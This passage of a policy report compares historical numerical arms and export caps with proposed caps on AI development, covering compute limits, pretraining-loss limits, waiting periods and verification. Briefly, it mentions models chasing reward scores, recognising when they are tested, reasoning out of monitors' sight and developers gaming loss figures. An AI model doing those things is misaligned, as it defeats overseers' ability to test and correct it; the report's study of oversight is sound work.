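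This time the main obstacle was China, which wanted companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland, to protect its own chipmakers. But American officials still refused by default to allow exports to Chinese-owned companies in most other places. Hong Kong suited both governments, because it lies outside the mainland's customs border but counts as part of China under American export rules. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

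The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre serving Chinese-owned companies above a total processing score of 12 million. About 760 H200s would reach that level. Data centres networked to work as one count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the chips between buildings. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips.

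Exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the final user is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. BIS formally withdrew most of the January 2025 framework, including the control on AI models. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or stop.

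In early December 2026, most advanced AI chips still need a licence for export to China. Officials may approve chips up to about the level of the H200, but they refuse anything faster by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipments. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so its details may change.

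### Did the redesigned chips defeat the controls?

Critics of performance thresholds say that manufacturers design around them, and this was largely true of the 2022 rule. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that calculated as fast as the restricted ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2,048 of these chips, called H800s, to train its V3 model, which came close to the best American models when it appeared in December 2024.

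DeepSeek's engineers had to write special software to manage the slower link and reserve 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip (15 per cent) for communication. Even a faster link would have required some of those units, so the loss was modest for a company with such capable engineers.

The 2023 rule cost Chinese companies more. They needed between six and seven H20s to match the processing power of one H100, plus the extra electricity and networking. A chip redesigned to comply with the rule was much worse for training models, though still good for running them.

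The controls also delayed China's legal access to advanced chips. The H200 came onto the market in 2024 but did not legally reach mainland China until August 2026, when Nvidia was already selling faster chips elsewhere. Companies' applications to ship more than 3.4 million chips in six months suggest that Chinese buyers did not regard smuggled, rented and domestic chips as adequate substitutes. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that was delayed or cancelled after the November rule, so renting chips abroad must have mattered to Chinese buyers too.

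These delays may shorten as China makes better chips of its own. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic chips already dominated the market. The controls probably helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor, although China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before 2022. In Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's terms, every good chip China can make itself raises the level below which American thresholds are useless.

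A threshold for each chip also does not limit a buyer's total computing power. A buyer with enough money and electricity can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, as supercomputer buyers did with clusters in the 1990s. The November rule partly addresses this by counting the processing power of a whole data centre, but only for American chips in data centres outside China.

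## Why were some caps accepted and kept, and what followed when they ended?

Eleven of the caps described so far had a numerical limit, which makes them easy to compare.

| Cap | Measure | Who chose the level, and how | Checking | Main evasion | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships, 1922–38 | Tons, gun bore | The naval powers, mostly from ships they already had | Governments' own reports, spies | False tonnage, large cruisers | Japan left, and the others raised the cap |
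| Nuclear tests, from 1974 | Kilotons | American and Soviet leaders, at the lowest figure the Pentagon would accept | Distant seismometers | None proved | Never formally, but both countries stopped testing |
| Iraq's missiles, 1991–2003 | Kilometres | UN Security Council, at the outer limit for a battlefield weapon | Inspectors in Iraq | Wider missiles, smuggled engines | Invasion |
| South Korea's missiles, 1979–2021 | Kilometres, kilograms | United States, to keep the missiles too weak for a nuclear warhead | Not public | Cruise missiles | The allies loosened it in steps, then dropped it |
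| Iran's enrichment, 2015–19 | Per cent uranium-235 | Negotiators, as part of a plan for a one-year breakout time | Inspectors and instruments | None known before Iran's open breaches | The United States left, then Iran exceeded it |
| Harmful recombinant cultures, 1976–78 | Litres | Biologists, who gave no reason for choosing 10 | University committees | None known | NIH made it a threshold for approval |
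| Altered bat viruses, from 2016 | Growth relative to the parent virus | NIH, after an offer from EcoHealth | EcoHealth's reports | Late report, dispute over measurement | NIH cut off the Wuhan laboratory |
| Exported computers, 1991–2006 | Operations per second | United States, following the market | Export licences | Clusters of legal machines | Seven increases, then a new measure |
| Exported encryption, 1992–2000 | Bits in a key | United States, to keep messages readable by the NSA | Export approval | Foreign products, printed code | The United States gave it up |
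| Satellite receivers, since the Cold War | Speed, height | Export rules, between the speeds of airliners and missiles | Makers build it in | Home-made software | Still in force |
| AI chips for China, from 2022 | Operations per second | United States, at about the level of a leading chip | Export licences | Redesigned, smuggled and rented chips | Still in force, at a higher level |

### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

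Rivals could save money and keep the same balance of power by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the risks of inspection help explain why. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a government could prove its honesty by allowing inspections. But inspectors who come to count missiles may also learn how to attack the base. An agreement has to reveal enough to show compliance, but not so much that the other side would gain more by using the information in a war.

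Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Without inspectors, the first state will keep to a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the first state can lose if the deal collapses. G is what it would gain from the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The discount factor δ is slightly below 1 because future gains count for less.

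A deal needs less checking when a cheater would gain less from a breach. Suppose δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. If the weapons are worth 60 to the cheater, the other state must have at least a 44 per cent chance of noticing the effort in each period. If they are worth only 30, an 11 per cent chance is enough.

If spies or satellites can already provide that chance, countries don't have to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain the naval treaties this way. The British Admiralty thought that small excesses in tonnage might escape notice but that a large one "would be readily detected". Armies and air forces were harder to watch because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers. Limits on them would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material were so low that an inspection would have shown France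 how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of legal ones, and a treaty followed in 1987.

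Several cases in the table fit this theory. Seismometers could measure Soviet tests from abroad, and Iran opened its civilian enrichment plants but not the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives. In Iraq, inspections conflicted severely with Saddam Hussein's security. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that hid weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to such places even after suspending its weapons of mass destruction programmes, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. The missile cap was easier to inspect, presumably because a visit to an engine test stand revealed little that could be used against Saddam himself.

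The theory explains less about what happens after a deal is signed. The model has no false alarms, though Coe and Vaynman say a modest number would not change their results. Under the nuclear testing cap, however, false or doubtful alarms helped delay ratification until 1990. The model also assumes that a state punishes any cheating it detects, but Britain knew that the Italian cruiser Gorizia was overweight and said nothing.

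Better monitoring could not have saved the Iran deal either, since the United States left while inspectors were reporting that Iran was within its enrichment limits. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that enforcement matters only once both sides are open to a deal. According to Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), successful agreements have served several purposes at once: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. The Washington treaty had broad appeal because it saved money, reduced the risk of a naval race and preserved the American and British lead over Japan.

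### When civilian and military uses look alike

Checking compliance is harder when outsiders cannot tell a weapon from a civilian product. It is also more intrusive when armies and industries use the technology widely, because inspectors see many things unrelated to the agreement.

Warships are easy to recognise, so the naval powers could do without inspectors in their shipyards. An enrichment plant for power stations looks much like one for bombs, but the nuclear industry is small and isolated, so inspectors can check it while learning little about a country's other forces. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, which makes anti-satellite weapons hard to identify. By the 1980s both armed forces and businesses relied on satellites, so inspectors looking for such weapons could also have learned a lot about unrelated activities. The United States and the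 Soviet Union held talks on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 without agreeing on a ban.

A technology can also become easier to control. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, unlike the space rockets, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the agreement, but the missiles had also become easier to tell apart from space rockets.

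Computers, encryption and AI chips have both problems, and rivals have not agreed on a mutual cap for any of them. Governments instead imposed caps through export rules, which they can enforce by refusing licences at home, without inspecting a rival's bases. But these rules give them little control over goods that have already left or that another country can make.

Recombinant DNA seems to be an exception. The technique was spreading quickly, and safe and dangerous experiments used much the same equipment, yet most biologists apparently kept to the limits. They had less to fear from inspection because colleagues, not military enemies, checked their work.

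Satellite navigation receivers are a better counterexample. They are widely used, and the same part could guide a car or a missile, but the cap has lasted for decades and barely affects civilian users. Whether a cap lasts may depend more on whether civilian and military users need the same performance than on whether their equipment is similar.

### Is zero easier to hold than a number?

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, asked how enemies can limit a war when they can hardly talk to each other. Each side has to guess where the other will stop, so they need a limit that both will recognise. "No gas" was such a limit in the Second World War, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom.

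Schelling, an economist, proposed a test in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if their answers match. He predicted that they would match only on simple limits, such as no use at all. Breaching a conspicuous limit is also more alarming, because neither side can be sure of finding another place to stop.

The history of nuclear testing partly supports Schelling. The 150-kiloton cap led to years of accusations, and its parties needed an understanding that excused slight breaches. The later halt to all tests has lasted among the largest nuclear powers since the 1990s, even without a treaty in force, although countries now accuse each other of small hidden explosions. Biologists also kept to their short moratorium, as far as anyone knows, but some broke the detailed guidelines that followed.

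Numerical caps also tend to change. The United States raised its computer threshold seven times in about a decade. When the naval powers abandoned the 35,000-ton limit, no other figure was an obvious replacement, so they had to bargain over a new one.

Even so, the 35,000-ton cap stayed in the treaties for 16 years, and nobody has proved that either superpower deliberately broke the 150-kiloton one. Schelling was writing mainly about unspoken bargains, while lawyers and diplomats wrote these caps down. In his later book *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he conceded that negotiators with enough time could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. He added that open negotiation can suffer from having too many options. This may be why negotiators so often borrowed a number, such as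 the weight of an existing battleship or the missile range in another agreement.

A complete ban can also be harder to agree on than a cap. The complete nuclear test ban is still not in force, while the cap on test size is. Coe and Vaynman point out that holding a country to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because a few hidden weapons beyond the hundred would change the balance of power much less. A ban doesn't guarantee compliance either. The Soviet Union secretly violated the treaty banning biological weapons.

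### Did the caps constrain anyone?

States comply with most of the treaties they sign. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept this but argue that it can be misleading, because states often sign treaties that require little more than what they would have done anyway.

That was true of several caps in the table when they began. The battleship cap allowed the ships the navies already had, and the nuclear testing cap let weapons designers continue most of their work.

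Other caps required real sacrifices, and most came with compensation or pressure. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific, South Korea received missile technology, and Iran received sanctions relief. Iraq was under pressure because it had just lost a war. After the sanctions on Iran returned, it did not keep to its cap for long.

A cap that restricts little at first can restrict more as technology improves. The 35,000-ton limit did not stop Japan from building anything it could afford in 1922, but by 1934 its designers were working on a battleship about twice that size. A government may therefore accept a cap at the current level quite easily and later want to leave it. Raising the cap regularly makes leaving less tempting, but it also means the cap prevents less.

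The good record of easy caps is a poor guide to whether a cap can stop something that a party badly wants. The harder cases suggest that the party would need a benefit that lasts as long as the cap, and that the other parties would need to decide in advance how to respond to cheating, which the naval powers failed to do.

Even these conclusions rest on few cases, and the cases are not independent. The United States set or helped set every cap in the table, so its politics and laws may explain some of the similarities. The table also includes only well-documented cases, and a successful secret evasion would look like compliance.

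Nobody can observe what would have happened without the caps. The naval powers might have stopped building battleships in the 1920s anyway to save money. Protests in Kazakhstan might have ended Soviet testing there even without a cap.

### Does progress leap when a cap ends?

A common objection to pausing AI is that chips would keep improving in the meantime, so developers could make a sudden leap once the pause ended. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for earlier examples of this effect, called an overhang. He searched 21 case studies of technical progress and a database with 135 entries, most of them on cost and production. He checked several hundred graphs for steady growth, a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then a rapid return to the old trend.

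The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers continued to develop jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. They did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. Few people were trying to break the record, so a more important technology might have adopted jet engines sooner.

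The graph for optical fibre matched the pattern, but a technical problem caused the pause. Engineers needed to make three changes at once to reach the next generation of cables. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, when new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. Heninger had no usable data on the cost of alcohol before and after Prohibition, the American ban of 1920 to 1933. People drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

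Heninger concluded that there were no good examples. He suggests that governments rarely lift a ban completely, that investors and skilled workers leave a restricted field, and that suppliers make slower progress when they lose a major customer. One of his examples is recombinant DNA, where guidelines replaced the moratorium. He describes the moratorium as covering all such experiments, but it covered only two types, so the case is less like a complete pause than he claims.

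In the comments on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, readers objected that a flat "no" was too strong, given the land speed record. One proposed the naval treaties as another example of overhang, because the United States built 141 aircraft carriers during the Second World War and its fleet's tonnage rose nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945. That reader also argued that aircraft had improved while the treaties held back shipbuilding.

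Heninger examined this case and consulted the blogger behind Naval Gazing. The tonnage data seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but the data mixed warships with support ships and were sometimes wrong by about a factor of ten. Heninger also thought that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation. The timing supports this view, because the limits on total tonnage ended in 1936 and the large expansion came with the war.

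Another objection, from a reader of AI Impacts, is that most technologies are limited by the difficulty of research on the technology itself, but AI may be limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. Heninger responds to this kind of argument by saying that AI companies buy so many of the relevant chips that a pause would slow the chips' progress too.

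Performance jumped after some of the caps in the table ended, mainly where people already had the means to exceed them. Iran had kept its centrifuges and engineers, and it went from 3.67 to 60 per cent enrichment in 21 months. American software companies already sold stronger encryption at home, so they could offer it abroad as soon as the rules changed. The computer threshold rose too often for much unused progress to build up between increases. The United States and Russia have not resumed the large nuclear tests that their cap prohibits.

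## What caps are proposed for AI, and what would they measure?

No government has yet capped how capable an AI model may be. Proposals to do so differ mainly in what they would measure. Some would limit the compute used to train a model or the compute a company uses for research. Others would limit pretraining loss, the abilities a model shows in tests, or how soon a company may use a new model to build the next one.

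### Training compute

A cap on training compute is easy to state, and developers can estimate roughly how many operations a training run will take before they start it. In 2025 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposed limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how AI might escape human control, published a much stricter draft treaty the same year. It would prohibit training with more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of many smaller runs.

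A company running 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed would reach MIRI's limit in about a day and Aguirre's in about 2.7 years.

Existing laws use training compute only to set reporting thresholds and do not prohibit exceeding them. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The count covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reader replied that because the claim covers only "most" models, the largest ones, such as Claude Fable, could still have used more. Most of the year's Claude models therefore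 used less than a tenth of the operations that Aguirre's cap would allow.

Kaplan says better algorithms now account for most of the growth in ability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, he thinks a developer that put no limits on its own research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run.

Improvements in training efficiency are a serious problem for any fixed cap. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a quarter of its previous amount each year. After two years, a developer under a cap of 10²⁶ operations could build a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁷ at the start. To hold ability steady, the cap would have to fall to about 6 × 10²⁴. American officials had to keep raising their threshold for exported computers as hardware improved, but a cap on training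 compute would have to keep falling. Lowering it may be harder, since each reduction would outlaw training runs that were previously legal.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the reporting laws, a tenth of California's, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains models more efficiently. He also said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

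MIRI's draft addresses efficiency gains by restricting research as well as training runs. That would keep the cap effective for longer, but governments would then have to decide which research to forbid, as the NIH did with genetic experiments.

### Computing power for research

Kaplan thinks computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes towards making models more capable, rather than the size of each training run.

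That share would include experimenting with algorithms and data, training stronger models, and using existing models to help with this work. Research that improved both safety and ability would also count. The rest of the company's chips could serve customers, watch for misuse or do pure safety research. In one example, a company without a limit uses 64 per cent of its computing power to improve its models and 19 per cent to serve customers. Under the plan, the share for improving models falls to about 20 per cent and the share for customers rises to 51 per cent. The company would publish the split regularly, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside audit.

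In a blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", meaning very fast progress driven by AI that does AI research. They don't think a year is enough to make AI safe, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

Customers would lose little at first under this plan, and might get more computing power. But the cap limits how fast models improve and sets no limit on how capable they may become. A developer that doubled its stock of chips could also double its research without exceeding 15 per cent. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely. They think the boundary matters little as long as companies can't do much to advance capabilities through work the cap doesn't cover.

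### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is closer to what a model can do, because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. A tester gives the model some text it has not seen, one token at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word.) At each step the tester notes the probability, p, that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

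L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N) / N

If the model is given "I really like" and assigns a probability of 50 per cent to "chocolate", which is the next word, the loss for that token is 0.69. A loss of 0.70 over a whole text means that the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 50 per cent, and a loss of 0.90 means about 41 per cent.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 had a loss of 0.732. He expects new "transformative capabilities" to appear at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and better at recognising when someone is testing them.

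He wants a series of "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would have to reach a definite milestone before crossing each limit. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

There may be little time to agree on the first limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months, by early February 2027, and to 0.68 in four months, by late March. At the old rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken about a year and a half. The forecast could easily be wrong, because it extends a short trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity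 As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

### The same text, two scores

Laboratories split text into tokens in different ways, so their losses are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token is then easier to predict, which lowers the average loss.

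Suppose two laboratories have equally good models, each with a total loss of 200 on the same text. The first splits the text into 250 tokens, so its loss is 0.80 per token. The second splits it into 330, so its loss is 0.61 per token. If the limit were 0.70, only the second laboratory would have crossed it.

Dividing by something that doesn't depend on the tokens, such as the number of characters, solves this part of the problem. If the text has 1,000 characters, both models score 0.20 per character. Several OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment was not hard and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal. They seem to be right about the arithmetic. But Davidmanheim's complaint was partly that a proposal made in good faith should not leave rivals to explain why it needs correcting.

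The laboratories would still have to agree on which text to use for measuring loss. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for its first Claude model to 0.225 for an unreleased one, so a cap of 0.70 would be meaningless on its scale. A common test would make results comparable, as standard displacement did for warships and the correction for local rock did for nuclear tests. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a competent third party could create one fairly easily.

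### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, and his best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The ability scores below are from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

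A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points stronger. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but their scores ranged from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the progress came from later training.

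Pachocki raised this objection himself, and it is hard to answer. He also listed three other difficulties: comparing laboratories, connecting a loss figure to tests that developers can act on, and not knowing how low loss can go. His phrase "and other measurements" could include a second limit on ability after reinforcement learning, but he has not said what it would be.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心 describes several ways, such as changing how training winds down or training the model partly for something other than predicting the next token. The finished product might be just as good, and customers don't pay for low loss. But a company could look worse on a broad test of ability only by selling a weaker product or lying about its results.

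Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on any text containing one but could still be very capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was a way to evade the cap or a real improvement. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting below Davidmanheim's post, also thought it must be easy to worsen loss while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that loss was harder to game than most other measures, but agreed that deliberately worsening it on a known text would be trivial.

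Both could be right. Loss is a good measure while nobody has a reason to distort it, as was the case when OpenAI produced its figures. If loss became the basis for a limit, developers would want their models to show a high loss rather than a low one.

Kaplan's third objection is that the cap could make AI more dangerous. If developers couldn't improve pretraining, they would apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models. Anthropic uses thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan compares four recent Claude models that went through later training together. In automated audits, the score for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) was 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

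As he says, this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, which may partly explain its good behavior. OpenAI worries more about a danger that better pretraining itself creates. A model with lower loss can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Kaplan accepts this but thinks monitors will improve along with the models. The evidence covers only four models from one company, which is too little to show which danger is greater.

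Larsen and colleagues agree that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still support a limit on loss as a first standard that developers could add to. They are more worried about overhang, because companies could keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, and a rival could steal those algorithms. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit pretraining research.

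Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures, including ability scores after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants to track how much of the work of building new models is done by AI. A set of measures is harder to game than a single one, but it gives developers more to argue about when the measures conflict.

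### Speed limits and tested abilities

Kaplan's employer has proposed a different kind of limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI. The most specific is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

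Suppose a developer finished a model on 1 January under a 90-day rule. Its researchers could use the model to test security or study alignment, but until April they could use only older models to improve the next generation.

The waiting period needs a test for "significantly greater capabilities", but no figure for how capable a model may be. Without that test, a developer could release many small improvements and argue that none of them counted. The permitted level rises whenever a wait ends, so the waiting period is not strictly a cap. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes this kind of lag from a freeze, under which companies could never use models above a chosen level for AI research. A freeze would be a true cap, but only on that use.

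Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate how much time these measures would gain.

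| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimated the effect of postponing pretraining by six weeks at only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime, though he thought this was slightly too low. All these figures are very uncertain. The figure in the first row is also based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland works with Larsen and Dean at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that prefers limits on research computing, so an independent estimate would be useful.

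Critics think a 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that Claude will take six more generations to reach a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland is less critical, reasoning that a short wait would at least let a company practise working under the rule.

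Amodei's fifth principle is closer to a cap. It would set capability thresholds and block a company from training or deploying a model beyond them unless its safety and security had improved to match. Regulators would test the abilities that worry them, so a developer could not avoid the thresholds by switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But the thresholds have no figures yet, and, as with the inability argument, a test can miss an ability that a model has.

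US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligent AI and systems with any of certain listed "precursor" traits. The bill is more like a ban than most of the other proposals because a list of traits needs no numerical limit. Its effect would depend on how broadly officials and courts read each trait.

### Who would set each limit, and when it could rise

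The figures in force today are all reporting thresholds. The proposed limits look like this.

| Limit | Level | Who would set it | What would let developers go further | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's compute cap | 10²⁷ operations in training | Governments | An international agreement to lift it | Proposal |
| MIRI's compute cap | 10²⁴ operations in training | Parties to a treaty | Confidence that AI can advance without catastrophe | Draft treaty |
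| Research computing | 15 per cent of a company's total | Companies at first, perhaps regulators later | A more durable agreement to replace it | Proposal |
| Common limits on loss | Not yet chosen | Developers together | A milestone in monitoring | Proposal |
| Legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days | Lawmakers, with an agency able to lengthen it | The end of the wait | Proposal |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | Anthropic | The end of the wait | Company pledge |
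| Capability thresholds | Not yet chosen | Government | Matching gains in safety and security | Proposal |

In the Sanders–Casar bill, which has not become law, Congress would choose the list of traits.

Of these limits, only the waiting period expires automatically, so nobody has to prove that a model is safe before developers move on. That makes it easier to accept but weaker, unless the agency uses its power to lengthen the wait. Most of the others require someone to judge whether the world is ready for more capable models. Pachocki's plan does not specify who would decide, and if the developers decided together, each would have a commercial interest in finding that they had reached the milestone.

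Amodei would let the government block models through a well-defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving it that power but still expects contested judgements because the science of assessing these risks is immature. Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers will soon find a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. If he is right, a limit tied to such evidence would either last much longer than its supporters expect or give way to commercial pressure before researchers found the evidence.

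Anthropic alone sets its own waiting period and is free to shorten or drop it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei said the period could grow longer over time, though he describes it as an experiment.

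## Could anyone check that an AI developer had kept to a cap?

An inspector could probably find a data centre large enough to train a frontier model. It is much harder to prove to a distrustful rival what its chips had been used for, and nobody has built dependable equipment for doing so. Limits on a company's research are harder still to check, because an outsider needs help from the company or its staff.

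*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors first check that a developer has told the truth about what its declared chips did. They then have to establish that it has no undeclared chips or computing time, since a developer could report truthfully on one data centre while hiding another.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They would combine several, so that one could catch what another missed.

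### Chips and data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and cooling. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could also register each chip and track it from factory to buyer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a register, with checks on who buys the chips and where they are after the sale. Most of its ideas come from a 2024 paper by Scher and Thiergart of MIRI.

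How much a cheater could hide depends on the level of the cap. The table gives the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would reach each level in 90 days, assuming each runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Training compute | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's cap) | About 325 | 0.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ operations (California's reporting threshold) | About 32,500 | 49 megawatts |
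| 10²⁷ operations (Aguirre's cap) | About 325,000 | 490 megawatts |

A site that draws half a megawatt could fit in an ordinary commercial building, while 490 megawatts would supply several hundred thousand homes. A strict cap is therefore much harder to check than a loose one. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a run just over MIRI's limit could be too small for these methods. A chip register would also start with gaps. CNAS thinks smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. If all of them were H100s, they could carry out four runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

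Al Ramiah and colleagues would also like the chips themselves to enforce the cap. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, need a new licence to continue, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. They acknowledge that such hardware is not ready.

### The training run

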